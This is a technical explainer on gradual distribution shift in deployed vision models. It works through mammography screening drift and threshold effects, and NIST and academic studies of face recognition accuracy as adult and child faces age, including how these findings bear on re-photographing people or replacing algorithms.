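# Gradual distribution shift in deployed vision models and how often to re-evaluate them

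## What changes over time, and how the loss is measured

A vision model takes images and returns a score or a label, such as the likelihood that a mammogram shows cancer or how closely two photographs of a face resemble each other. Developers fit the model to a collection of labelled images, test it on other images from roughly the same period, and release it. Hospitals, police forces and border agencies may then run it for years, while people grow older, clinics replace their scanners and the mix of patients changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop and test a model and the data it processes in use. Two narrower terms are input drift, a change in the images themselves whether or not accuracy suffers, and performance drift, a change in the model's measured error rates. In a 2024 joint statement by Brady, Allen and colleagues, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing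 and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise hospitals to check a model's accuracy on their own patients before adopting it and to keep monitoring for drifts in accuracy afterwards.

The performance of Google's mammography system, version 1.2, drifted even though the model did not change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report running it at twelve London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The system scored 9,266 cases without influencing any woman's care. The team had used images from about 2016 to choose a threshold, the score above which the system recommends calling a woman back for further tests. They aimed to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the system's recall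 rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team moved the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, though the 10% was still more than five points above the human rate for the same weeks.

Screening found cancer in fewer than one in a hundred of these women, so nearly all the excess recalls were false alarms. Yet the system ranked the images as well as it had on the old data. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 in both periods.

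### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the probability of each answer given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Here X is the image and Y is the correct answer. For example, suppose a clinic uses a model to classify photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, then buys a camera that gives warmer colours. The new photographs look different, but the correct label for any given photograph is the same as it would have been before.

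Suppose instead that the camera stays the same and melanoma becomes more common among the clinic's visitors. Melanomas and harmless moles still look as they did before, but their proportions change. This is label shift, also called prevalence shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. For example, if the clinic labels photographs "suspicious" or "not suspicious" and dermatologists revise their criteria, the same photograph's label can change overnight. These definitions follow *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025).

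Papers differ in how they write label shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) write it with P(Y|X) fixed, which cannot hold in general. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) equals P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so if each disease looks the same but becomes more common, the probability that an ambiguous image shows disease must rise. For example, a faint shadow on a chest X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia during an epidemic than outside one. The paper's correction procedure reweights the class probabilities for each image, which fits the version with P(X|Y) fixed.

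Which shifts can occur depends partly on where the label comes from. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) ask whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing a photo of a mole would not change the biopsy result, because the disease causes the mole's appearance, but it might well change a dermatologist's visual grade, because the image causes the grade. Biopsy labels are subject to prevalence shift and to what they call manifestation shift, where the disease itself comes to look different in the body. Visual grades are subject to annotation shift, a change in the graders' habits or training. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation or annotation shift without strong assumptions or new labels. A change of scanner (acquisition shift) can affect tasks with either kind of label.

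Diagnosing the cause of a shift matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a light recalibration of the outputs can often deal with a change in prevalence but may make matters much worse when the true cause is a new scanner. The two causes can also produce similar changes in the model's scores. They tend to occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note of temporal shift generally in *Drift Happens*.

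### A change in prevalence, worked through

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no test for a disease is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose a model's sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 95% while the disease becomes ten times rarer.

| Per 10,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
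|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 900 | 90 |
| False positives | 450 | 495 |
| All positive calls | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 66.7% | 15.4% |

In general, with prevalence p, the share of positive calls that are right is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

An audit that measured only sensitivity and specificity would show no performance drift here. A doctor who acts on the positive calls would notice considerable drift, because one positive call in three is wrong at 10% prevalence and more than five in six are wrong at 1%. The calculation assumes that the remaining cases look like the old ones. If the disease becomes rarer and the remaining tumours are also smaller, sensitivity will probably fall too, and the shift is no longer a pure label shift.

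### Gradual, step and cyclic change

A step change happens on a particular date, a gradual shift builds up over time, and a cyclic change recurs, as the seasons do. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a step change and a gradual shift in breast screening. In the first simulation, the scanner's manufacturer installed new software that sharpened every image, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. In the second, a hospital phased out one scanner while another took over its work, and the balance changed gradually throughout the changeover.

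Research on "concept drift" divides the slow cases further, using a confusing set of names that *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) collects. In that paper, gradual drift means that old and new conditions coexist while the new one takes a growing share, as with the two scanners. Incremental drift means that the conditions themselves change a little at each step, which is closer to what happens to a face. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as two coexisting mechanisms that generate the data, and incremental drift as one mechanism whose parameters slowly change. The terms are not used consistently, though. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a patient's ageing as an example of gradual drift, and under the formal definitions in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), a mixture of old and new may or may not be incremental.

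Someone deciding how often to re-test a model can usually treat all slow change as one category. The exception is a scanner changeover, when an auditor can split the images by scanner and may find that the error rate for each scanner is steady and only the average is changing. There is no equivalent way to split images when the change comes from faces ageing.

Guan and colleagues observe that an abrupt fall in performance looks like an incident, whereas a gradual decline may go unnoticed unless someone is measuring continuously. Cyclic change looks like decay when a summer test set is compared with a winter one, and may not show up at all in two tests exactly a year apart.

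### Three ages

The model's age, the elapsed time between two images and the age of the person shown are easy to confuse. The model's age is the time between the end of its training data and the image it is processing. Holzinger and Colletti measure how accuracy changes with model age using a drift matrix, a table of accuracy by the last period in the training data and the period of the test. In a system that recognises people, the elapsed time is the time between the enrolled image (the stored reference picture) and the probe image (the later picture that the system compares with it).

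Suppose a woman has her passport photograph taken in 2016, aged 30, and a border gate compares her with it in 2026, using a model whose training images end in 2024. The elapsed time is ten years, the model is two years old, measured from its latest training images, and the traveller is 40. A new passport photograph would reset only the elapsed time, and retraining the model on current images would reset only the model's age. Neither would change the traveller's age, so if 40-year-olds are harder to recognise than 30-year-olds, that difficulty would remain.

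The effects of age and elapsed time are also hard to separate. A person's age at the gate is their age at enrolment plus the time elapsed since then, so among people who enrolled at 30, each extra year of elapsed time is also an extra year of age. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs data from people who enrolled at many different ages.

A mammography model has no enrolled image from which to measure elapsed time, but its threshold was set on images from a particular period. In the London trial, those images were eight years older than the ones the model was used on.

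### Error rates, and what a fixed threshold does to them

Sensitivity is TP/(TP + FN) and specificity is TN/(TN + FP), where TP, FN, TN and FP are the counts of true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. The recall rate in screening is (TP + FP) divided by the number of people screened. It can be calculated without knowing who had cancer, which is why the London team could act on it after two weeks.

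The other rates need a reference standard, the best available truth for checking an output, and the choice of standard can affect them more than any drift. On the older images, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 0.541 when they counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months. For the same women and the same model, sensitivity was 0.913 when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. To compare 2016 with 2023 fairly, they had to re-score the older cases against the three-month standard available for the newer ones. Biopsy has a related weakness as a standard, because doctors mainly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious. Castro and colleagues warn that a test set with biopsy labels therefore does not represent all lesions.

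In one-to-one face recognition, as at a passport gate, the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. In a database search, the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them, and the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return someone. The false positive identification rate can rise as the database grows, even if nobody's face changes. For example, if comparisons were independent and the false match rate were one in ten million, a search for someone not enrolled would return a wrong person about 10% of the time with one million records and about 26% of the time with three million.

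All of these measures except AUC depend on a threshold, so a small shift in scores can change them substantially. Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve, and the scores of women with cancer follow another of the same width, centred 2.93 standard deviations higher. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the healthy centre gives a specificity of 95%, a sensitivity of 90% and an AUC of 0.98. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, the ranking is unchanged and AUC remains 0.98, but the false positive rate rises from 5% to 12.6% and sensitivity rises to about 96%. If the scanner instead lowers every score by the same amount, sensitivity falls to 78%.

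The effect is stronger for stricter thresholds because they sit further out in the tail of the curve. Again assuming a bell curve, a face recognition system with a threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons would make about ten in a million after the same rise of half a standard deviation.

Measured results are much like the arithmetic. In breast-screening experiments, Roschewitz and colleagues set a threshold on one maker's scanner and applied it to images from three others. AUC fell little, if at all. On one of the unseen scanners, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295, but it rose to 0.651 after they realigned the scores with the original distribution, which required no labels. On the other two scanners, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64 after realignment. Sensitivity and specificity had still drifted apart on those two, but the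 index did not show this because a gain in one offset a loss in the other, which makes a single summary number a poor thing to monitor.

Adjusting the threshold does not always restore a model's performance. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial system on three makes of mammography machine in a Swiss screening programme. With the same threshold for all three, a score of 23 out of 100, the system flagged 23.5% of images from the Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. Sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. With a separate threshold for each make, sensitivity on Philips rose to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three.

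### Following the same sites, or comparing different ones

A longitudinal design follows the same people or sites over time, while a cross-sectional design compares different groups at one time. Guan and colleagues note that the mathematics is identical, since both designs compare two sets of data. The designs differ in which other factors could explain the gap.

The London trial follows each screening service over time and compares it with itself, which removes many differences between places. The main bias comes from everything else that changed between 2016 and 2023. Kelly and colleagues name new machines, human readers who had become more inclined to clear a case, and a changing mix of patients, but they do not try to estimate how much each contributed to the rise in recalls. In designs that follow individuals, some people also never come back. The team's study of older images generally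 required a later clear screen to confirm that a woman was healthy, and the team concedes that this may have excluded underserved women who could not attend regularly.

The Swiss study is a cross-sectional comparison of 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, so the groups may differ in more than the machine. Breast density, for example, varied somewhat between women imaged on different machines. Blum and colleagues used regression to adjust for density, age, first attendance, family history and previous surgery, and the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the others. This is fairly convincing evidence about scores, but the evidence on sensitivity is weaker because only 35 of the cancers came from Philips machines, and the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% sensitivity runs from 48% to 81%. Each site also used one machine at a time, so the effect of a machine is hard to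 separate from any unrecorded differences between sites.

*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* separates "temporal drift" from "setting drift" but attributes both to the same causes, including patient populations, workflows and testing protocols. A difference between hospitals today can therefore suggest how a change of equipment would affect one hospital over time, but it cannot establish the effect, because the hospitals may also differ in other ways. Comparing today's 30-year-olds with today's 60-year-olds to study ageing has the same flaw, since people born thirty years apart differ in more than age.

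The two designs are most useful together. In the 2015–2016 images, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. They later listed the newer machine among the changes in London, where recall began at 11.3% and 12.3%. These figures are close enough to 10.9% to make new equipment a leading explanation, but they don't prove it, because the women, the sites and possibly the thresholds also differed.

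## Adult faces in police photographs, up to eighteen years apart

Police usually take a new photograph when they arrest someone for a second time. The resulting dated records cover millions of faces, and researchers have used them for their largest measurements of how elapsed time affects face recognition. The best-known measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests face recognition algorithms. Developers submit their algorithms as sealed software, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers cannot access. The software stays the same throughout the test, as it generally does in service until the owner installs an upgrade, so any loss of accuracy with elapsed time comes from the faces and the photographs.

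### NIST's ageing test

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults in a database and searched it with later photographs of the same people. They report 10.3 million searches in their summary and just under 11 million beside the detailed results. All the photographs came from routine arrests in the United States.

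They counted misses in two ways. In the first, a search fails if the right person is not at the top of the list of candidates, however low the scores are. This suits a detective who will look at the candidates anyway. In the second, a search fails if the right person scores below a threshold, set so that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the database would return anyone. This suits a system without a human checking each result, such as one that looks for duplicate driving licences.

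The table shows both miss rates for a leading algorithm, SenseTime's version 003 from December 2019, and for a middling one, Innovatrics's version 005 from September 2019. With the threshold applied, the Innovatrics algorithm ranked between 45th and 50th of about a hundred.

| Years between photographs | SenseTime-003, not top of list | SenseTime-003, below threshold | Innovatrics-005, not top of list | Innovatrics-005, below threshold |
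|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 0.21% | 0.46% | 0.46% | 3.43% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.28% | 0.64% | 0.63% | 5.90% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.31% | 0.76% | 0.78% | 8.86% |
| 6 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.86% | 0.92% | 12.22% |
| 8 to 10 | 0.35% | 1.01% | 1.06% | 15.44% |
| 10 to 12 | 0.40% | 1.22% | 1.24% | 18.81% |
| 12 to 14 | 0.47% | 1.55% | 1.49% | 23.21% |
| 14 to 18 | 0.33% | 1.96% | 1.78% | 28.74% |

Between the midpoints of the first and last bands, the mid-tier algorithm, Innovatrics-005, lost about 1.7 percentage points a year at the threshold, and the leading one, SenseTime-003, lost about 0.1. Grother and colleagues observe that the more accurate algorithms make fewer errors after 18 years than mid-tier ones make after four. The gap is wider for these two, because SenseTime-003 missed fewer people after 14 to 18 years than Innovatrics-005 missed within two.

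Most of the middling algorithm's misses come from the threshold. After 14 to 18 years, the right person scored below it in 28.74% of searches but was missing from the top of the list in only 1.78%. So in at least 26.96% of searches, the algorithm ranked the right person first out of three million, but with a score too low to pass the threshold. A police force whose staff review every list would hardly notice the effect of ageing, while an automatic system using the same software and photographs would miss more than one person in four.

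Aging photographs also added more misses than a growing database when Grother and colleagues compared the two at a looser threshold, where one search in a hundred for someone not enrolled returns a candidate. For every algorithm they plotted, enlarging the database from 640,000 people to 12 million added considerably fewer misses than letting the photographs age by up to 18 years. As a database grows, its owner has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms steady, but not by much. If the scores of different-person pairs followed a bell curve, a database 19 times larger would need a threshold only about half a standard deviation higher. But real databases also contain twins, siblings and people enrolled twice under different names, whose scores are much higher than they would be under a bell curve. At the stricter threshold in the table, misses rose faster once the database passed three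 million.

The trend in the table reflects more than ageing, because each row describes a different group of people. The last row contains only people whom police photographed at least 14 years apart. Grother and colleagues date the collection to 2002–2017, so the first photograph in each of those pairs must come from 2002 or 2003, and old cameras may explain some of the loss in accuracy. Those dates also rule out gaps longer than 16 years, so the row probably contains few pairs, if any, close to 18 years apart. Several leading algorithms, including SenseTime-003, put the right person first more often in the last row than in the one before. Faces don't become easier to recognise after 14 years, so the mix of people or pictures must have changed.

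Mistakes in the data also matter when error rates are this low. The team inspected 600 misses from a related mugshot test and found that about 15% were pairs of different people whom the records treated as one person, and another 30% or so involved pictures of tattoos that happened to contain a face. They later removed some unsuitable images, but a miss rate of 0.2% may still reflect errors in the records as much as errors by the algorithm. The ageing test also included no searches for people outside the database, so it can't show whether false alarms change as photographs get older.

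### Newer algorithms

The 2021 figures describe software that is now more than five years old. NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and the algorithms have improved a great deal. *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, covers algorithms delivered up to March 2024 and tracks successive versions from one developer, Rank One Computing. In one-to-one comparison, with a threshold that allows one false match in a million, the developer's false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. In searches of 1.6 million people, with a false alarm rate of 1%, its miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023. These are overall rates, with no separate figures for old photographs.

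For long gaps, Grother and colleagues present a newer test that uses photographs of travellers entering a country by air. They enrolled 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group, and ran 3.8 million searches with photographs taken ten to fifteen years later. Because people were enrolled at a range of ages, the test can separate the effect of age from that of elapsed time, which the mugshot table cannot do. With Panasonic's algorithm of August 2023, misses increased only slowly between ten and fifteen years. With Clearview AI's algorithm of February 2024, accuracy was highest for people between 30 and 60, and men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years, when faces change quickly. The team also tested algorithms from NEC and IDEMIA and concluded that some algorithms are much less affected by ageing than others.

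A developer's overall rank does not reliably show how well its algorithm handles old photographs. In the February 2023 edition of the NIST test, NEC came first on mugshots at least 12 years apart, CloudWalk on border photographs at least ten years apart, and SenseTime on one of the general mugshot searches, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC in one of the July 2024 tests, and in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved top performance in the latest search benchmark. A buyer with many old photographs would still need to look up the results for long gaps between photographs.

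Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, workshop slides from June 2026, lists long-term ageing among the errors that still remain, along with children, injuries and very poor photographs. He writes that face search will always succeed under certain conditions, one of which is that the enrolled photograph is "not more than X years old", but he gives no value for X.

In the same slides, Grother warns that keeping old algorithms is risky and urges owners to replace them regularly. He compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave the pair a score that 48% of different-person pairs would also reach. Two newer algorithms, one from 2024 and one from 2025, found a strong match, with a score that fewer than one in two million different-person pairs would reach. Grother also enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those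 of 12 million other people, and current algorithms found it using a photograph of him from 2021. These examples involve only two people, so they don't show how often the algorithms fail.

The gains from replacement may be getting smaller. In a 2025 talk, the vendor ROC said error rates fell exponentially from 2017 to 2022 but only linearly since 2023. It left open whether progress is slowing or some of the easier test sets are nearly solved.

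### A starting score and a slope for each person

NIST's table shows how many people an algorithm misses after a given time, but not how quickly any one person's score falls. Grother and colleagues say themselves that they do not estimate a rate of ageing. To do that, a researcher needs several photographs of each person and a model that allows people to differ. Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University fitted a mixed-effects model to mugshots, a type of model whose use on irises researchers have disputed. In its simplest form, each person has a starting score and a slope:

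sᵢⱼ = (β₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + u₁ᵢ)tᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score when the system compares person i's enrolled image with their j-th later image, and tᵢⱼ is the time between the two. The average person starts at β₀, and their score changes by β₁ a year. Person i's starting score differs from the average by u₀ᵢ, and their yearly change by u₁ᵢ. The last term, eᵢⱼ, covers whatever is peculiar to one photograph, such as the lighting or a new beard. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (β₀ and β₁), which are the same for everyone, with random effects (u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ), which vary from person to person.

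The variation between people matters more than the average. Suppose u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations τ₀ and τ₁. Then at elapsed time t, 99% of people have an expected score above

β₀ + β₁t − 2.33 √(τ₀² + τ₁²t²).

In an invented example, the average score starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.1 a year, with τ₀ = 0.7, τ₁ = 0.05 and a threshold of −2.3. The average person's expected score stays above the threshold for 30 years, but the lowest 1% of people have fallen below it after ten. If everyone's score fell at the same rate, this would take nearly 14 years, so a model without differences in slope would overstate the safe period by almost four years.

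In *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017) used mixed-effects models to study two commercial algorithms, COTS-A and COTS-B. Their mugshots came from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida (18,007 people), and the Michigan State Police (9,572 people). On average, each person had eight or nine photographs taken over eight and a half to nine years. COTS-B's developer had trained it on the Florida photographs, so the team tested it only on the Michigan ones.

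On their charts, Deb and colleagues mark the longest elapsed time at which each algorithm could still verify 99% of people, given photographs of average quality. This is 10.5 years for COTS-A, in both collections, and 8.5 years for COTS-B. The COTS-A figure is for a threshold at which the algorithm accepts 0.01% of different-person pairs. The charts also show a looser threshold of 0.1%. Deb and colleagues don't state in words which threshold the 8.5 years refers to, but 0.01% is more likely, since it is the only one they use in their conclusions.

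A system can still be useful past its limit. COTS-A could still verify 95% of people two or three years after it had dropped below 99%. The limits also depend on the quality of the photographs. When the team left quality out of the model, the limit for COTS-B was 5.5 years instead of 8.5, and the limit for COTS-A on the Michigan pictures was 9.5 instead of 10.5. An agency that cannot control the quality of its photographs should probably use the shorter limits.

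Different thresholds probably explain much of the gap between the 99% success rate after ten years and the result for the middling algorithm in NIST's test, which missed 19% of people after 10 to 12 years. The 99% rate was measured at a lenient threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. NIST's allowed one false alarm in a thousand searches of three million people each, or roughly one false match in three billion comparisons (if the algorithm simply compares the probe with every record). A passport office that quotes the 10.5 years therefore needs to check that its own threshold is no stricter than one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

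The people in these collections are also unusual, since more than 80% are men and police photographed all of them repeatedly over at least four years. Grother and colleagues note that facial ageing sped up by drug use may be more common among people in mugshots than among passport holders. The algorithms are now about a decade old, and Deb and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis periodically as the technology changes.

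### Under three years in a German test centre

Mugshots are taken at irregular intervals and under varying conditions. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, avoided much of this variation by inviting the same volunteers back to a photo studio with standard lighting and fixed cameras. The BEZ is a biometric test centre on the campus of Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University, where the university's researchers work with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The centre enrolled 492 people, with an average age of about 31. For the face study, the team selected 2,476 photographs, taken between June 2022 and February 2025, of people with neutral expressions and no glasses. They name two commercial algorithms and three open-source ones, ArcFace, AdaFace and DLIB.

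They found that a person's scores varied more from one day to another than over the whole period. Ageing can still matter over longer periods, because its effect builds up in one direction while day-to-day variation goes up and down. Day-to-day variation can easily be larger than the effect of ageing over two and a half years, and smaller over fifteen. A single pair of photographs therefore gives very little information about ageing, even if both were taken in a studio.

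To estimate a trend, Schulz and colleagues fitted

Δs = β₀ + β₁t + e,

where Δs is the score of the enrolled image compared with itself, minus its score against a later image. An image matches itself almost perfectly, so even a photograph from the following day would show a loss, and β₀ absorbs this. The slope β₁ is the average loss over time. Unlike Best-Rowden and Jain, the team fitted one line to everyone's comparisons together. People who visited the studio often therefore count for more, and the result cannot show whether a small group is ageing much faster than the rest.

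Comparing the algorithms by their slopes would be misleading. Although they all give scores between 0 and 1, a fall of 0.02 may be trivial for one algorithm and serious for another whose same-person scores lie close to the threshold. A fair comparison would set every algorithm to the same false match rate and count how many more genuine pairs each one rejects as the time between photographs increases.

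Many passports are valid for ten years, nearly four times as long as the BEZ study has lasted. NIST's table can be used to test how risky it would be to extrapolate that far. A straight line through an algorithm's miss rates for the first two bands, which cover gaps of up to four years, can be extended to 16 years, the middle of the last band. For SenseTime-003, the line predicts a miss rate of 1.8%, and NIST measured 2.0%. For Innovatrics-005, it predicts 22%, and NIST measured 28.7%. For SenseTime-005, a later version, it predicts 2.1%, and NIST measured 4.9%, more than twice as high. All three predictions were too low, and the owner could not have known from the early figures which algorithm would stray furthest from its line.

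Errors of this kind are to be expected even if scores fall linearly. With the invented numbers above, fewer than one person in ten thousand would have an expected score below the threshold at the end of the BEZ study's time span. The share would be 1% after ten years and about 7% after fifteen. A panel of 400 people would probably include nobody below the threshold after two and a half years, so the later increase could not be predicted from the rejections at that point. A short study needs to track scores and how they spread out between people, and using them to estimate miss rates many years ahead calls for caution.

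### A new photograph or a new algorithm

If nobody in a database returns for a new photograph, the average age of the photographs grows by a year every year. The owner can track this from the dates on the photographs, without labelling anything. Grother and colleagues write that only scheduled re-capture, such as when a passport is renewed, can mitigate ageing, but their results show that a better algorithm can also make a large difference by tolerating changes in a face.

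The table below compares the two remedies by their miss rates at NIST's strict threshold. Each figure is a simple average of the two-year bands, which assumes that searches are spread evenly over the life of a photograph. Innovatrics submitted Innovatrics-006 in October 2020, about a year after version 005.

| Algorithm | New photograph every ten years | New photograph every four years |
|---|---|---|
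| Innovatrics-005 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Innovatrics-006 | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| SenseTime-003 | 0.75% | 0.55% |

An owner of Innovatrics-005 would have gained slightly more from photographing people every four years than from installing the next version. Switching to the leading algorithm would have helped far more than either, and after that, more frequent photographs would have prevented only about two misses per thousand searches. Photographing people more often therefore helps most when an owner cannot replace a mediocre algorithm.

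A passport office can require a new photograph, but a police force cannot call people in to update its files. A new photograph may introduce errors if the office is wrong about who is in it. Grother and colleagues give the example of an access system that replaces the enrolled image after each successful entry. If it lets in the wrong person, it will store that person's face under someone else's name. The evidence on whether to keep the old photograph as well is mixed. NIST's 2010 evaluation found considerable benefits from using all the pictures of a person, but after the team cleaned up the newer mugshot set, searches against only the most recent photograph were more accurate than searches against all of them.

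The owner of a system can replace its algorithm without photographing anyone again, but only by keeping the original photographs and processing them all again. This is because each developer has its own format for templates, the numerical summaries that an algorithm makes from a face. The old threshold also becomes meaningless, because algorithms score on different scales. In the Lennon comparison, one of the modern algorithms gave a score of about 6,804 and the other gave 0.41, and both were strong matches.

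A newer version of an algorithm is not always better on old photographs. Rank One's miss rate for photographs taken 14 to 18 years apart fell from 67% with version 004, from October 2018, to 10% with version 010, from November 2020. But between versions 007 and 009 it rose from 18% to 20%, even as the miss rate for gaps of up to two years fell.

SenseTime's upgrades show a sharper reversal. From version 003 in December 2019 to version 005 in December 2020, the miss rate fell from 0.46% to 0.36% for photographs taken within two years of each other, but rose from 1.96% to 4.93% for those taken 14 to 18 years apart. An owner who tested the upgrade only on recent photographs would have seen an improvement and installed software that missed two and a half times as many of the people with the oldest pictures. The test set for a replacement needs to include pairs taken as many years apart as the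 oldest photograph in the database is old.

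## Children's faces

A photo of a child goes out of date much faster than one of an adult, because the child's face is still growing. In a 2017 study of adult mugshots, Anil Jain and his co-workers estimated that a commercial algorithm could verify 99% of people for 10.5 years at a false match rate of 0.01%. In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, Deb, Nain and Jain (2017) tested a commercial algorithm at the same false match rate. It accepted only 64.5% of pairs of photos of the same child taken one year apart, and 38.2% of pairs taken three years apart. Both papers call the algorithm COTS-A, but it may not be the same product, and the children's photos were less uniform than mugshots.

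The children's collection holds 3,682 photographs of 919 children aged 2 to 18, two-thirds of them boys. On average, each child has four photographs spread over 4.2 years. In some, the child wears a cap, scarf or glasses. Besides COTS-A, the team tested FaceNet, an open-source algorithm the team had retrained on 1,119 other children, and the sum of the two algorithms' scores. The table gives the share of same-child pairs accepted at a looser false match rate of 0.1%.

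| Algorithm | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| COTS-A | 81.94% | 49.33% |
| FaceNet, retrained on children | 83.77% | 59.80% |
| Both combined | 90.18% | 73.33% |

The study's best-known figures, true accept rates of 90.18% and 73.33%, are for the combined system. Its false non-match rate rose from 9.8% to 26.7%, or about 8.4 percentage points a year. The commercial product alone would have rejected half the children after three years.

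Deb and colleagues also fitted the mixed-effects model from the mugshot work. Average scores fell by 0.22 to 0.24 standard deviations a year, and boys' scores fell faster than girls'. They estimate from the model that COTS-A could verify 80% of the children for up to 2.5 years. This is hard to reconcile with their own measurements, since a straight line between 81.94% and 49.33% gives about 57% at 2.5 years. The likely reason is that the model's trend lines describe each child's expected score, and a single bad photograph can score well below it.

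The paper's results for database searches look far more encouraging. The combined system put the right child first, above the threshold, in 77.9% of cases after one year and 75.4% after seven. The team concludes that identifying missing children is feasible over seven years. But it would be strange for searches to lose only 2.5 points in six years when one-to-one comparisons lost 17 in two. Seven years was also the longest gap in the collection, and the paper does not report how many children reached it, so the seven-year figure is weak evidence.

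### Eight years of school photographs

The Young Face Aging (YFA) collection is a better record. A group at Clarkson University in New York built it by returning to local schools every six months. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) uses 3,831 of its photographs, taken between 2016 and November 2023, of 330 children aged 3 to 18. The photographers worked in classrooms with a good camera and asked for neutral expressions, and the team discarded very blurred pictures. These conditions are easier for face recognition than those at most border posts.

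The team ran one open-source algorithm, MagFace, with a single threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.1% across the whole collection. They treated each photograph as a possible enrolled image and compared it with later photographs of the same child. The table shows false non-match rates converted from their acceptance rates, with the number of children in brackets.

| Age at enrolment | 0.5 to 2 years later | 2.5 to 4 years | 4.5 to 6 years | 6.5 to 8 years |
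|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 2.2% (88) | 3.7% (65) | 13.3% (55) | 36.9% (20) |
| 5.5 to 7 | 2.1% (133) | 4.8% (82) | 14.1% (63) | 19.8% (43) |
| 7.5 to 9 | 1.7% (161) | 4.3% (99) | 14.3% (88) | 34.4% (51) |
| 9.5 to 11 | 1.1% (141) | 4.6% (112) | 11.3% (89) | 24.5% (39) |
| 11.5 to 13 | 0.3% (114) | 4.2% (65) | 10.8% (41) | 27.8% (4) |
| Simple average | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 28.7% |

The average false non-match rate rises faster after the fourth year. Between the midpoints of the bands, it rises by 1.4 percentage points a year at first, then by 4.2, then by 8.0. A straight line through the first four years of data would have predicted 10% for the last column, about a third of the measured rate. The same method also gave predictions that were too low for adult mugshots, but the error was much smaller for two of the three algorithms.

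The last column is the weakest part of the table. Its bottom row has data from only four children, since someone enrolled at 11.5 is already 18 when the column begins. The averages in Singh and colleagues' abstract give this row as much weight as the row with 51 children, but weighting by the number of children barely changes the result (28.1% instead of 28.7%).

A more serious problem is that the published confidence intervals are too narrow. The 95% interval is 24.9% to 30.6% for the four oldest children and 33.9% to 39.8% for the 20 youngest. About a thousand independent comparisons would give intervals this wide, and the same is true of the other cells, whether they hold 4 children or 161. But several photographs of one child are not independent, because a child whose face has changed a lot will tend to fail in all of them. In the extreme case, where each child's comparisons either all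 succeed or all fail, the interval would be roughly 6% to 72% for the four oldest and 20% to 58% for the 20 youngest. The correct intervals are wider than the published ones and narrower than these. Deb and colleagues avoided the problem in their score model by resampling whole children, which is the right method here too.

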